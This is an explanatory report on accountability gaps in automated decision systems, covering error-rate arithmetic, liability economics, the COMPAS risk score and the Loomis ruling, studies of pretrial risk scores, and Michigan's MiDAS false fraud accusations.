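# Accountability gaps when AI builders are not subject to their own systems

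## Who builds, who buys, who is judged and who bears an error

Governments, courts and employers use automated decision systems to score, sort and flag people. One estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, another selects benefit claims for fraud investigation, and others rank job applicants. All of these systems make mistakes, and a mistake can deprive someone of a benefit, a job or their liberty. An accountability gap exists when errors harm people and nobody able to prevent them has to answer for them or pay compensation.

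The builder is the company, agency or team that designs and makes the system. Laws often use the term "developer", and a builder that sells its system is also a vendor. The buyer is the organisation that obtains the system and uses it on people; statutes tend to call it the "deployer". The affected person is anyone the system scores, sorts, accuses or otherwise harms, whether or not they ever use it. One organisation can be both builder and buyer, as when an agency writes its own fraud software. Builders and buyers are much less often affected people. An engineer in steady work does not claim unemployment benefit, and the official who orders a fraud detector seldom has a claim that it would examine. Builders and buyers are not subject to their own system when the people who decide how much to test it, and what should happen after it flags someone, will never be flagged themselves.

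*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how vendors of public benefits software have earned large sums by promising savings that did not materialise, while people whom the software falsely accused of fraud lost jobs or went bankrupt. Gilman directs a legal clinic and writes as an advocate, but acknowledges that the fraud is real. Thieves took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, much of it through organised identity theft. Buyers therefore have a real problem to solve, but the people falsely accused bear the harm when the software is wrong.

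### How a tool can be 90% accurate and mostly wrong

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications for a benefit, and 3% of them ask for money the applicant is not entitled to. That 3% is the base rate, meaning how common the thing being predicted is in a group. The agency buys a tool that flags 80% of these wrong applications and 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
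| Wrong applications | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Applications with nothing wrong | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

The 970 people wrongly flagged are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, here 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are innocent, here 970 out of 1,210, or about 80%.

Both figures describe the same tool, and a vendor would probably advertise the more flattering one. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the tool sorts 89.7% of applications correctly, but one that flagged nobody would manage 97%. The false discovery rate is high mainly because the base rate is low. If 30% of applications were wrong, the same tool would flag 2,400 people rightly and 700 wrongly, and the false discovery rate would drop to about 23%. At a base rate of 3%, the false positive rate would have to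 fall to about 2.5% for even half the flags to be right. When base rates differ between groups, a tool also cannot in general satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once.

The harm a flag does depends on how the agency responds to it, which these rates don't measure. If a clerk rings each applicant to ask for a missing payslip, 970 false positives lead to 970 phone calls, but if the agency stops the money before asking, 970 households go without it. The builder has most control over the error rates and the buyer over the response to a flag, so either of them could prevent a good deal of the harm.

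### The share of harm borne

Economists have a standard way to model whether people will take care to avoid harming others. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) considers injurers and victims who have no contract with each other, such as drivers and pedestrians. An injurer who spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h, and p falls as x rises. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the amount spent on care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible.

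The same reasoning fits a builder with a small change. Let x be the amount of care the builder takes (testing, checking the data, paying for human review), let c(x) be what that care costs, and let H(x) be the harm to expect from the errors that remain. Society would minimise

c(x) + H(x)

but the builder minimises

c(x) + s·H(x)

where s is the share of harm borne: the fraction of the harm, from 0 to 1, that returns to the builder as a cost, whether through damages, fines or lost sales.

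A check that costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm leaves society $4 million better off. If the builder bears only a share s of the harm, it saves s times $5 million, so the check is worth making for the builder only if s exceeds 0.2. At s = 0.1, the builder would spend $1 million to save $500,000. Society benefits from more spending on care until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of harm, but the builder stops once the next dollar would prevent less than 1/s dollars of harm, which is $10 if s is 0.1. The builder can therefore spend too little on care even if nobody at the firm is careless or malicious.

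One reason s might be low is that injurers sometimes escape liability. Shavell points out that if courts make the injurer pay in only a fraction q of cases, damages have to rise to h/q to restore the incentive. So if only one wronged claimant in ten recovers anything, and that claimant recovers exactly what they lost, s is 0.1, and bringing it back to 1 would take awards ten times the size of the loss. The problem is worse when the harm is small. Shavell gives the example of a precaution that would certainly prevent a harm and costs a hundredth as much as the harm. If the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, nobody sues, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution. A few weeks of lost benefit can easily be worth less than a lawsuit costs.

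Sellers of ordinary products also face pressure from customers, who will pay less for a product they know is dangerous. That pressure works poorly here because the buyer is not the person harmed. An agency will complain about a tool that crashes or wastes its investigators' time, but it has less reason to complain about one that frightens eligible people into dropping their claims. The dropped claims may even appear in its accounts as a saving.

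Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar result for firms that deploy AI agents. In their model, each firm chooses how much to spend on checking its agents' work based on how much unchecked failures would reduce its own profits. As that exposure approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the minimum feasible level. This result is derived from the model, not observed in firms, and it follows rather directly from the assumption that firms maximise profit. The smaller model above has the same weakness, since conscience would lead some engineers to make the $1 million check at any s.

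It also assumes that the builder knows H(x). A builder that never hears from the people its system harms cannot weigh the harm properly, however large its share. Distance from its own system therefore keeps a builder from both bearing the consequences of an error and learning about it, and a remedy that restores only the consequences may have little effect.

### Four barriers to accountability

In principle, the law could push s towards 1. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that tend to prevent this when computers are involved. Cooper, Moss, Nissenbaum and colleagues reworked all four for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

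The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who was at fault when many people contributed. One team collects the data, another company supplies a pre-trained model, a third group picks the version that performs best, and a fourth monitors it in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes the same problem in general-purpose AI, where responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and outsiders can rarely trace a harm to a particular design choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody can hold an actor liable for a harm without first tracing the harm to that actor, so liability depends on records of who decided what. Cooper and colleagues think this tracing is hard but technically possible.

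Nissenbaum's word "bugs" covers errors of modelling, design and coding that the software trade treats as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a statistical model always gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%, whose developers can describe every missed cancer as expected as long as it meets that figure. The developers of the benefits tool in the table could likewise say that it performs exactly to specification when it flags 970 people who did nothing wrong, even though somebody chose that specification.

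The computer is also a convenient scapegoat, because people who can blame a machine look less hard for a person to blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested where such blame goes. They gave 199 American participants written accounts of accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI system itself. About 36% put part of the blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. Depending on how one counts, blame moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI. The range is wide, and answering an online survey about chatbots is quite different from hearing a benefits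 case as a juror. Still, in many places a victim's share of the fault is deducted from their compensation, so blaming the machine can leave the victim with less money.

Ownership without liability is the most direct barrier to accountability. Firms claim strong property rights in their software and cite trade secrecy to refuse independent auditors. Yet they disclaim responsibility for what the software does, and their terms of service exclude liability for harm.

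Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think it is too hopeful to expect better rules to remove these obstacles. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that some arrangements leave nobody capable of answering, and that some organisations profit from keeping things that way. Their main example is an autonomous agent whose operator nobody could identify. The argument seems weaker for a fraud detector or a hiring tool, since an agency or a company is nearly always responsible for the decision, and the difficulty is in getting it to answer. Even then, a firm can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish liability, which means compensating a victim, from accountability, which means stepping forward to answer for the harm.

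### Risks that run one way

So far the complaint has been about too little care. If the check instead cost $6 million and prevented $5 million of harm, society would be better off without it, but people would still get hurt. Would they have any claim?

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) argues that victims should recover when their injury comes from a nonreciprocal risk, one clearly greater than, and different in kind from, any risk they impose in return. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger the pilot, so the pilot should pay for damage on the ground. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other for a collision unless one of them flew negligently. The same goes for ordinary drivers. Fletcher contrasted this with the "paradigm of reasonableness," under which a victim recovers only if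 the risk did more harm than good overall. In one of his examples, a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship lashed to a dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but still let the dock's owner recover the money.

An eligible claimant poses no comparable risk to the firm that built the fraud detector or the agency that runs it. If reasonableness is the test, the claimants who received the 970 false flags may get no compensation, provided the tool saves enough public money. On Fletcher's account, they are owed compensation anyway, unless the builder has an excuse, such as being unable to know of the risk. That excuse would be hard to use for a builder that has measured the detector's false positive rate.

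Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason why reciprocity should matter, and thinks two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. For most automated decisions, this changes the reasoning about who should bear an error more than the conclusion. Claimants can avoid the tool only by giving up the benefit they are claiming, whereas the builder can test the tool and the buyer can check its output before acting. Who benefits is less clear, because honest claimants may also gain if fraud control keeps a programme solvent.

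Virginia Eubanks, who reported on American welfare technology in her book *Automating Inequality*, suggested a simple test. *Tech Tools Profile, Police and Punish Poor* (2018), a review in the newspaper Street Roots, describes it as asking whether people would tolerate the tool if it collected its information from the middle class. The test is about political voice, since people with lawyers and attentive representatives would get a bad tool withdrawn quickly. The answer is a guess, and a tool that people would tolerate could still be unfair. But some real comparisons are possible, because, as Gilman observes, nearly every American eventually deals with some programme that screens for fraud, if only through taxes or Medicare. One can compare how a tax office treats a taxpayer it has flagged with how a benefits office treats a flagged claimant.

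### Should builders have to face their own systems?

Requiring builders to be subject to their own systems mostly does not work as a way to close the accountability gap, though the idea is appealing.

Judges are not defendants, and nobody thinks criminal courts would improve if judges occasionally had to stand trial. We want a judge to have no personal stake in the case. Judges are kept in check because they have to give reasons and a higher court can overturn them.

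Subjecting a builder's staff to its own system can also give the builder too little financial reason to prevent errors. Suppose 20 of its staff join the pool of 10,000 applicants and suffer from errors exactly as everyone else does. They bear about 0.2% of the harm, so their share of the $5 million that the check would prevent is roughly $10,000, while the check costs $1 million. Pilots differ because they stand to lose their lives in a crash, which is reason enough for care however many passengers share the risk.

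Staff who were subject to their own system would not suffer from its errors as other people do. A well-off engineer wrongly flagged by a welfare tool loses a payment the household can do without, and can ask a colleague what went wrong. A claimant who depends on the payment may be unable to pay the rent. Including staff is still useful as a form of testing because it can reveal some errors, but it doesn't make them share the harm. For example, an engineer who receives the agency's fraud notice may discover that no ordinary person could understand it.

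Liability is another way to raise s, because it makes the builder or buyer compensate the people it harms. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues for liability on the grounds that the people whom risk tools misjudge now bear the losses from the errors, and that shifting those losses to providers would give providers a reason to improve. Under a negligence rule, a builder that took due care owes nothing for the errors that remain, so it has no reason to count them when deciding how many people to score. Strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour for the parties best placed to prevent harm, makes the builder pay for those errors too. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues note that Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to how much each contributed. However, Shavell estimates that lawsuits cost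 a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and they cannot recover more than a defendant owns.

A buyer can also cancel a contract or withhold payment. This affects the builder quickly, but it protects the people affected by the system only if the buyer treats harm to them as a product failure. A regulator can penalize the builder even if the victim notices nothing. Shavell's general rule is that lawsuits work well when victims can readily see how the harm came about, and regulation works well when finding out takes effort by the state. The rule clearly favors regulation when people never learn that software rejected their application.

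Recourse is a practical way for an affected person to learn of a decision, contest it and have it corrected. It reduces the harm directly and shows the builder and buyer where the system goes wrong. In public benefits, recourse usually takes the form of an individual hearing. Gilman thinks these hearings are vital but badly suited to software that can make the same mistake thousands of times, and close to useless if nobody will open the system for inspection.

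Giving affected people a say in the design would come earlier than any of these. Eubanks (2018), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science*, argues that the people targeted by the most punitive systems know things about those systems that data scientists do not, and should help set the profession's standards. Cooper and colleagues see a risk that affected people who take part in the design will be counted among the many hands that built the system, and that a builder looking for someone to blame can then point to them.

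## COMPAS: a criminal risk score its subjects could not inspect

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, a private company now trading as equivant, built it and sold it to sheriffs and corrections departments. The defendants it scores cannot find out how it turns their answers into a score.

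The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), described COMPAS as a tool to help corrections staff place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. A COMPAS report shows three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, at all and violently. A separate section lists needs such as housing or drug treatment.

The non-profit news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson et al., 2016). According to ProPublica, the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that education and employment count towards the score, but it did not disclose the calculation, which it said was proprietary.

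Buyers have used the scores at several stages of a criminal case. In Broward County, Florida, they mainly informed decisions to release or hold people before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and sentencing judges then received the scores in the department's background reports on convicted defendants. Northpointe had not built COMPAS for sentencing, as the tool's developer told ProPublica (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

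### The dispute over Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters tested the score. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to court records, and found that about 4% of a random sample of 400 matches were wrong. Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. For the error rates they used 7,214 people and treated every score of five or more as a flag. These are their counts for the two largest groups:

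| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 (51.4%) | 966 (39.4%) |
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. It had also failed to flag white reoffenders far more often than black ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

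Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about six in ten for both groups. The last row of ProPublica's table supports this and shows that a flag was, if anything, slightly more reliable for black defendants. Critics also objected that five was too low a cut-off, but the imbalance remains at higher cut-offs. When ProPublica counted only scores of eight and above, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged.

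### Why both sides can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two tests conflict whenever the base rates differ. Her argument links each group's base rate, p, and false positive rate, FPR, to two other quantities:

- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffended. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool did not flag.

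The four always satisfy

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In a group of N people, of whom pN reoffended, the tool correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN. For each correct flag, it makes (1−PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

With the Broward counts, the three factors are:

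Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The middle factor, which measures how reliable a flag is, narrows the gap a little. The other two factors create the gap, because black defendants had a higher base rate of reoffending and COMPAS flagged a larger share of those who reoffended.

If Northpointe had given both groups the PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37.4%) that ProPublica found for all defendants together, the false positive rates would have been 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, purely because the base rates differ. If it had instead given both groups the overall false positive rate of 32.4% and the same false negative rate, about 67% of flagged black defendants would reoffend but only 56% of flagged white defendants. A flagged white defendant could then fairly complain that the flag meant less. When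 base rates differ, no tool can equalise the PPV and both error rates unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone at all.

The size of the gap, however, depends on the tool's accuracy. If 80% of flags were right in both groups, and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rates would be about 17% and 10%. Builders therefore can't use the arithmetic as an excuse not to improve their tools, and COMPAS had room to improve. It ranked the risks of two random defendants correctly 63.6% of the time in ProPublica's data and 68% in Northpointe's own study, which cited 70% as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

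Which test matters more depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova works out the case where they get a harsher penalty than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 days in jail and no flag meant release, black defendants in Broward who would not have reoffended would have spent 6.4 more days in jail on average than their white counterparts. If a flag instead brought drug treatment or help with housing, as the designers of COMPAS intended, the same gap in false positive rates might do little damage. Somebody has to choose between the tests, as Amsterdam later did for a welfare model, and a vendor has no special authority to make that ethical choice.

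The base rates may be misleading because they count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference reflects policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample, which raised the overall base rate from about 36% to 45%. This mistake affects the PPV too but hardly changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

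### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The background report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

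Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the court's use of the score violated his right to due process. He said that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. He also objected that COMPAS assessed him by the behaviour of a group and took his sex into account.

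The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions about his criminal history and their answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). He could correct a wrong answer and argue from other evidence that the score was too high.

A defendant can spot a wrong answer but can't see whether COMPAS gives an answer the wrong weight. An expert for Loomis testified that the sentencing court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men, and neither could prove it because the method was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of gender anyway, because it found that leaving gender out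 would make the scores less accurate for both men and women.

It did restrict the score. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

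- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. It also needs regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
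- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply. A judge may use the score to decide whether a defendant can safely stay in the community but not whether to imprison them, and for a defendant hoping for probation those are nearly the same question. The warnings are also weak, because they give a judge reason to doubt every score but no help in finding the wrong ones.

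Loomis himself gained nothing. The judge had said after sentencing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that the other reasons would have been enough. Both statements weaken his case, but if a judge's later assurance is decisive, it is hard to see how any defendant could show that a score had hurt them.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but the court had declined without giving a reason.

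A risk score does not have to be secret. From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky used a pretrial score with 12 yes-or-no questions and a fixed number of points for each. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) prints it in full. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a total of 14 or more meant high risk. A defendant with 14 points could show that the pending case was a clerical error and that the correct total was seven, which meant moderate risk. A defendant who corrects a COMPAS answer cannot know whether the correction made any difference. Secrecy may not even protect much of value. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did.

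A state can test a risk tool without seeing its formula, because it already has the scores and later arrest records it needs. ProPublica tested COMPAS using only that information. New York had checked COMPAS on its own offenders by 2012 and found it satisfactory. California's reviewers could not recommend it in 2007, though a later study there found the general score reliable and the violence score below standard. Wisconsin had used COMPAS statewide for four years without testing it on its own population, and trade secrecy does not explain that omission, although it does explain why Loomis could not challenge his score.

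### What each side stood to lose

Northpointe was not a party to the case and could not have owed Loomis anything. It could have lost customers if the court had banned the score from sentencing, and Abrahamson remarked on its obvious financial interest in the score's continued use. After the ruling, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced the unanimous decision on the company's website. The vendor bears almost none of the harm from a wrong score unless errors become so common or so public that buyers leave.

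Judges have something to lose when they release someone who then commits a crime, but not when they jail someone who would have done nothing wrong, because only the first mistake is ever visible. McKay describes Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have turned up in court if he had been released.

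The imbalance grows before elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon after. Pretrial misconduct barely changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges at pretrial hearings who cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. This is the scapegoat problem from the previous section, except that the judge can blame the computer before anything has gone wrong.

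The defendant suffers nearly all the harm from a false positive and may lose a job and a home as well as liberty. Crime victims suffer much of the harm from a false negative, and a fair account of risk scores has to include them.

### What scores change in court

The best evidence on how scores affect decisions comes from before 2025, and most of it concerns tools other than COMPAS. It suggests judges respond to scores, though the effects are usually smaller than either supporters or critics expected.

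Until June 2011, judges in Kentucky learned only whether a defendant was a low, moderate or high risk. The legislature then recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The economist Alex Albright, whose study McKay reports, compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for the group just below and did not change for the group just above, although the scores had stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature if something went wrong.

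*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration after judges began to receive risk scores at sentencing. An earlier version of the paper reports that the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

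The strongest design is the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use the PSA statewide, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). The PSA uses age and nine facts about criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. A second formula turns its scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The court commissioner who set bail saw this recommendation in only a random half of first hearings.

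The final results, published in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), show that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, 45% went free without paying when the commissioner saw the PSA, against 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group were linked to new crime before their cases ended, against 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change either.

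The researchers suspect two causes. The PSA separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seemed to have little effect, since the researchers estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If that is right, even a perfect score would not have improved outcomes much.

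*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from the trial to compare the commissioner's decisions with the PSA's recommendations. In the group of cases where the commissioner did not see the recommendations, the decisions differed from them about 30% of the time, usually by being more lenient. The PSA recommended cash bail for 344 people in that group, and the commissioner released 195 of them without it. Showing the commissioner the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

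By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a large study of another American city, found that 90% of judges could have had fewer missed court dates and new arrests by following the score while releasing the same share of defendants. The study compared judges who were assigned cases more or less at random. Overriding the score raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, and nearly 70% of judges did worse when overriding it than a coin flip would have. The best 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones on mental health, drug use and money.

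The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the score ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County would have used them, with a harsher cut-off than the commissioner's own, which produces more false positives even when the ranking is good. The two studies also examined different tools in different places. So a score might rank defendants better than most judges do and still harm people if officials set the cut-off badly.

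The best defence of risk scores is that unaided judges make mistakes too, some of them let race influence their decisions, and nobody can inspect how a judge weighs the factors in a case. Abolishing the scores would leave defendants with those judges. However, this defence only supports tools that have outperformed the local judges in a test, and a defendant can learn little from a test in another city.

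### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

Governments are still buying such tools. The Michigan Department of Corrections announced that it would begin testing a new way of classifying prisoners at selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026 (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*). Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, helped develop it. A prisoner's security level affects how freely they can move and whether they can take vocational or college courses. The department has a serious reason to try the tool, since assaults on American prison staff rose by 77% between 2019 and 2024. It plans to see how the tool performs before deciding whether to use it more widely.

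It expects predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate, but its announcement did not explain how it arrived at that figure. The figure means little without the underlying error rates. ProPublica found that only 20% of COMPAS's predictions of violent reoffending came true. A 30% improvement would raise that to 26%, and 74% of the predictions would still be wrong.

In March 2026 a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a framework for agencies choosing or using AI. The Council's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) followed in September and applied the framework to three kinds of tool, including the software that state prisons use to classify inmates. Agencies are not required to follow the framework.

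In its announcement, Michigan did not say which facts about a prisoner the tool would use, whether staff could override it, or how the department would check for bias. Unless the department discloses more, a prisoner whom the tool moves to a stricter level will have less information than Loomis, who could at least check the answers to 21 questions.

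## MiDAS: Michigan's false accusations of unemployment fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse more than 40,000 people of claiming benefits fraudulently, and most of the accusations were wrong. Judges decided how to act on COMPAS scores, but MiDAS could issue a fraud determination, calculate a penalty and start taking the person's tax refunds before any official had looked at the case.

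Gilman writes that the system cost $47 million and replaced a thirty-year-old one. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole unit that investigated fraud. Three companies worked on the project. FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software to the agency's needs. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, helped write the specification and then managed the project on site. The third was SAS Institute, which sells analytics software.

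The agency supplied the simple if-then rules, known as logic trees, that decided who had committed fraud, so it was a builder of MiDAS as well as the buyer. When claimants later sued in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, FAST and CSG told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that MiDAS used no artificial intelligence of any kind, which seems to be true but made no difference to the people accused.

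### From a discrepancy to a debt

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with wage records and other official data, going back six years. Gilman reports that the agency had not converted all its old records accurately, and that MiDAS lacked information from paper documents people had sent in more recently.

The wage records also had too little detail, because employers reported wages by the quarter while people claim unemployment benefits by the week. MiDAS divided a quarter's wages by 13 and treated the result as the pay for every week.

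Suppose someone earns $650 a week for six weeks of a 13-week quarter and is out of work for the other seven. MiDAS would spread the $3,900 over the whole quarter, at $300 a week. The claimant truthfully reports no pay for the seven weeks without work, and so appears to have hidden $2,100. If the agency had paid $200 in benefits for each of those weeks, it could demand the $1,400 back plus a penalty of four times that amount, $5,600, for a total of $7,000.

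Averaging is accurate only for people who earned the same amount every week. It gives wrong results for people who lost or found a job mid-quarter, and unemployment insurance exists for those people. CSG had recommended averaging as a fallback for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible account of their earnings, but MiDAS used it to identify suspects. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, which should have made any reader suspicious. Australia's Robodebt scheme later relied on averaging too.

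After finding a discrepancy, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Judge Batchelder described the form in her dissent from a 2023 ruling of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, which FindLaw publishes as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The word "fraud" did not appear on it. The first question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and the software ignored the answer "no". The second asked why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits and offered eight answers:

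- "I needed the money" led to an automatic finding of fraud. So did saying that someone else had filed the claim or reported for the claimant.
- Four answers describing some kind of mistake, such as confusing net pay with gross, led to a demand for repayment without a fraud penalty.
- "Other" was the only answer that took the case out of the automatic process.

Claimants had no way to say that they had been eligible. MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud by default if they did not answer within 10 days, or 14 days for those who used paper. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic findings involved people who had not replied.

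Many of them had probably never seen the form. MiDAS posted it to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they stopped claiming benefits, sometimes years before. Evidence in the Cahoo case shows that the agency emailed claimants who had chosen email, though Gilman writes that it sent no emails telling people to check their accounts. The message was generic and did not mention fraud. Paper forms went to the last address on file. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and the agency did not follow them up.

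The notice of the fraud finding went out the same way, and the claimant then had 30 days to appeal. The notice did not explain that people with a good reason could appeal late. Auditors found that the agency had failed to answer over 90% of calls to the number printed on its letters. The queue of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), although it had started to grow before the agency began using MiDAS.

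After the 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for the money plus interest at 1% a month. If the claimant did not pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. She also admitted that she used to delete the agency's emails, as many people would after they stopped claiming benefits.

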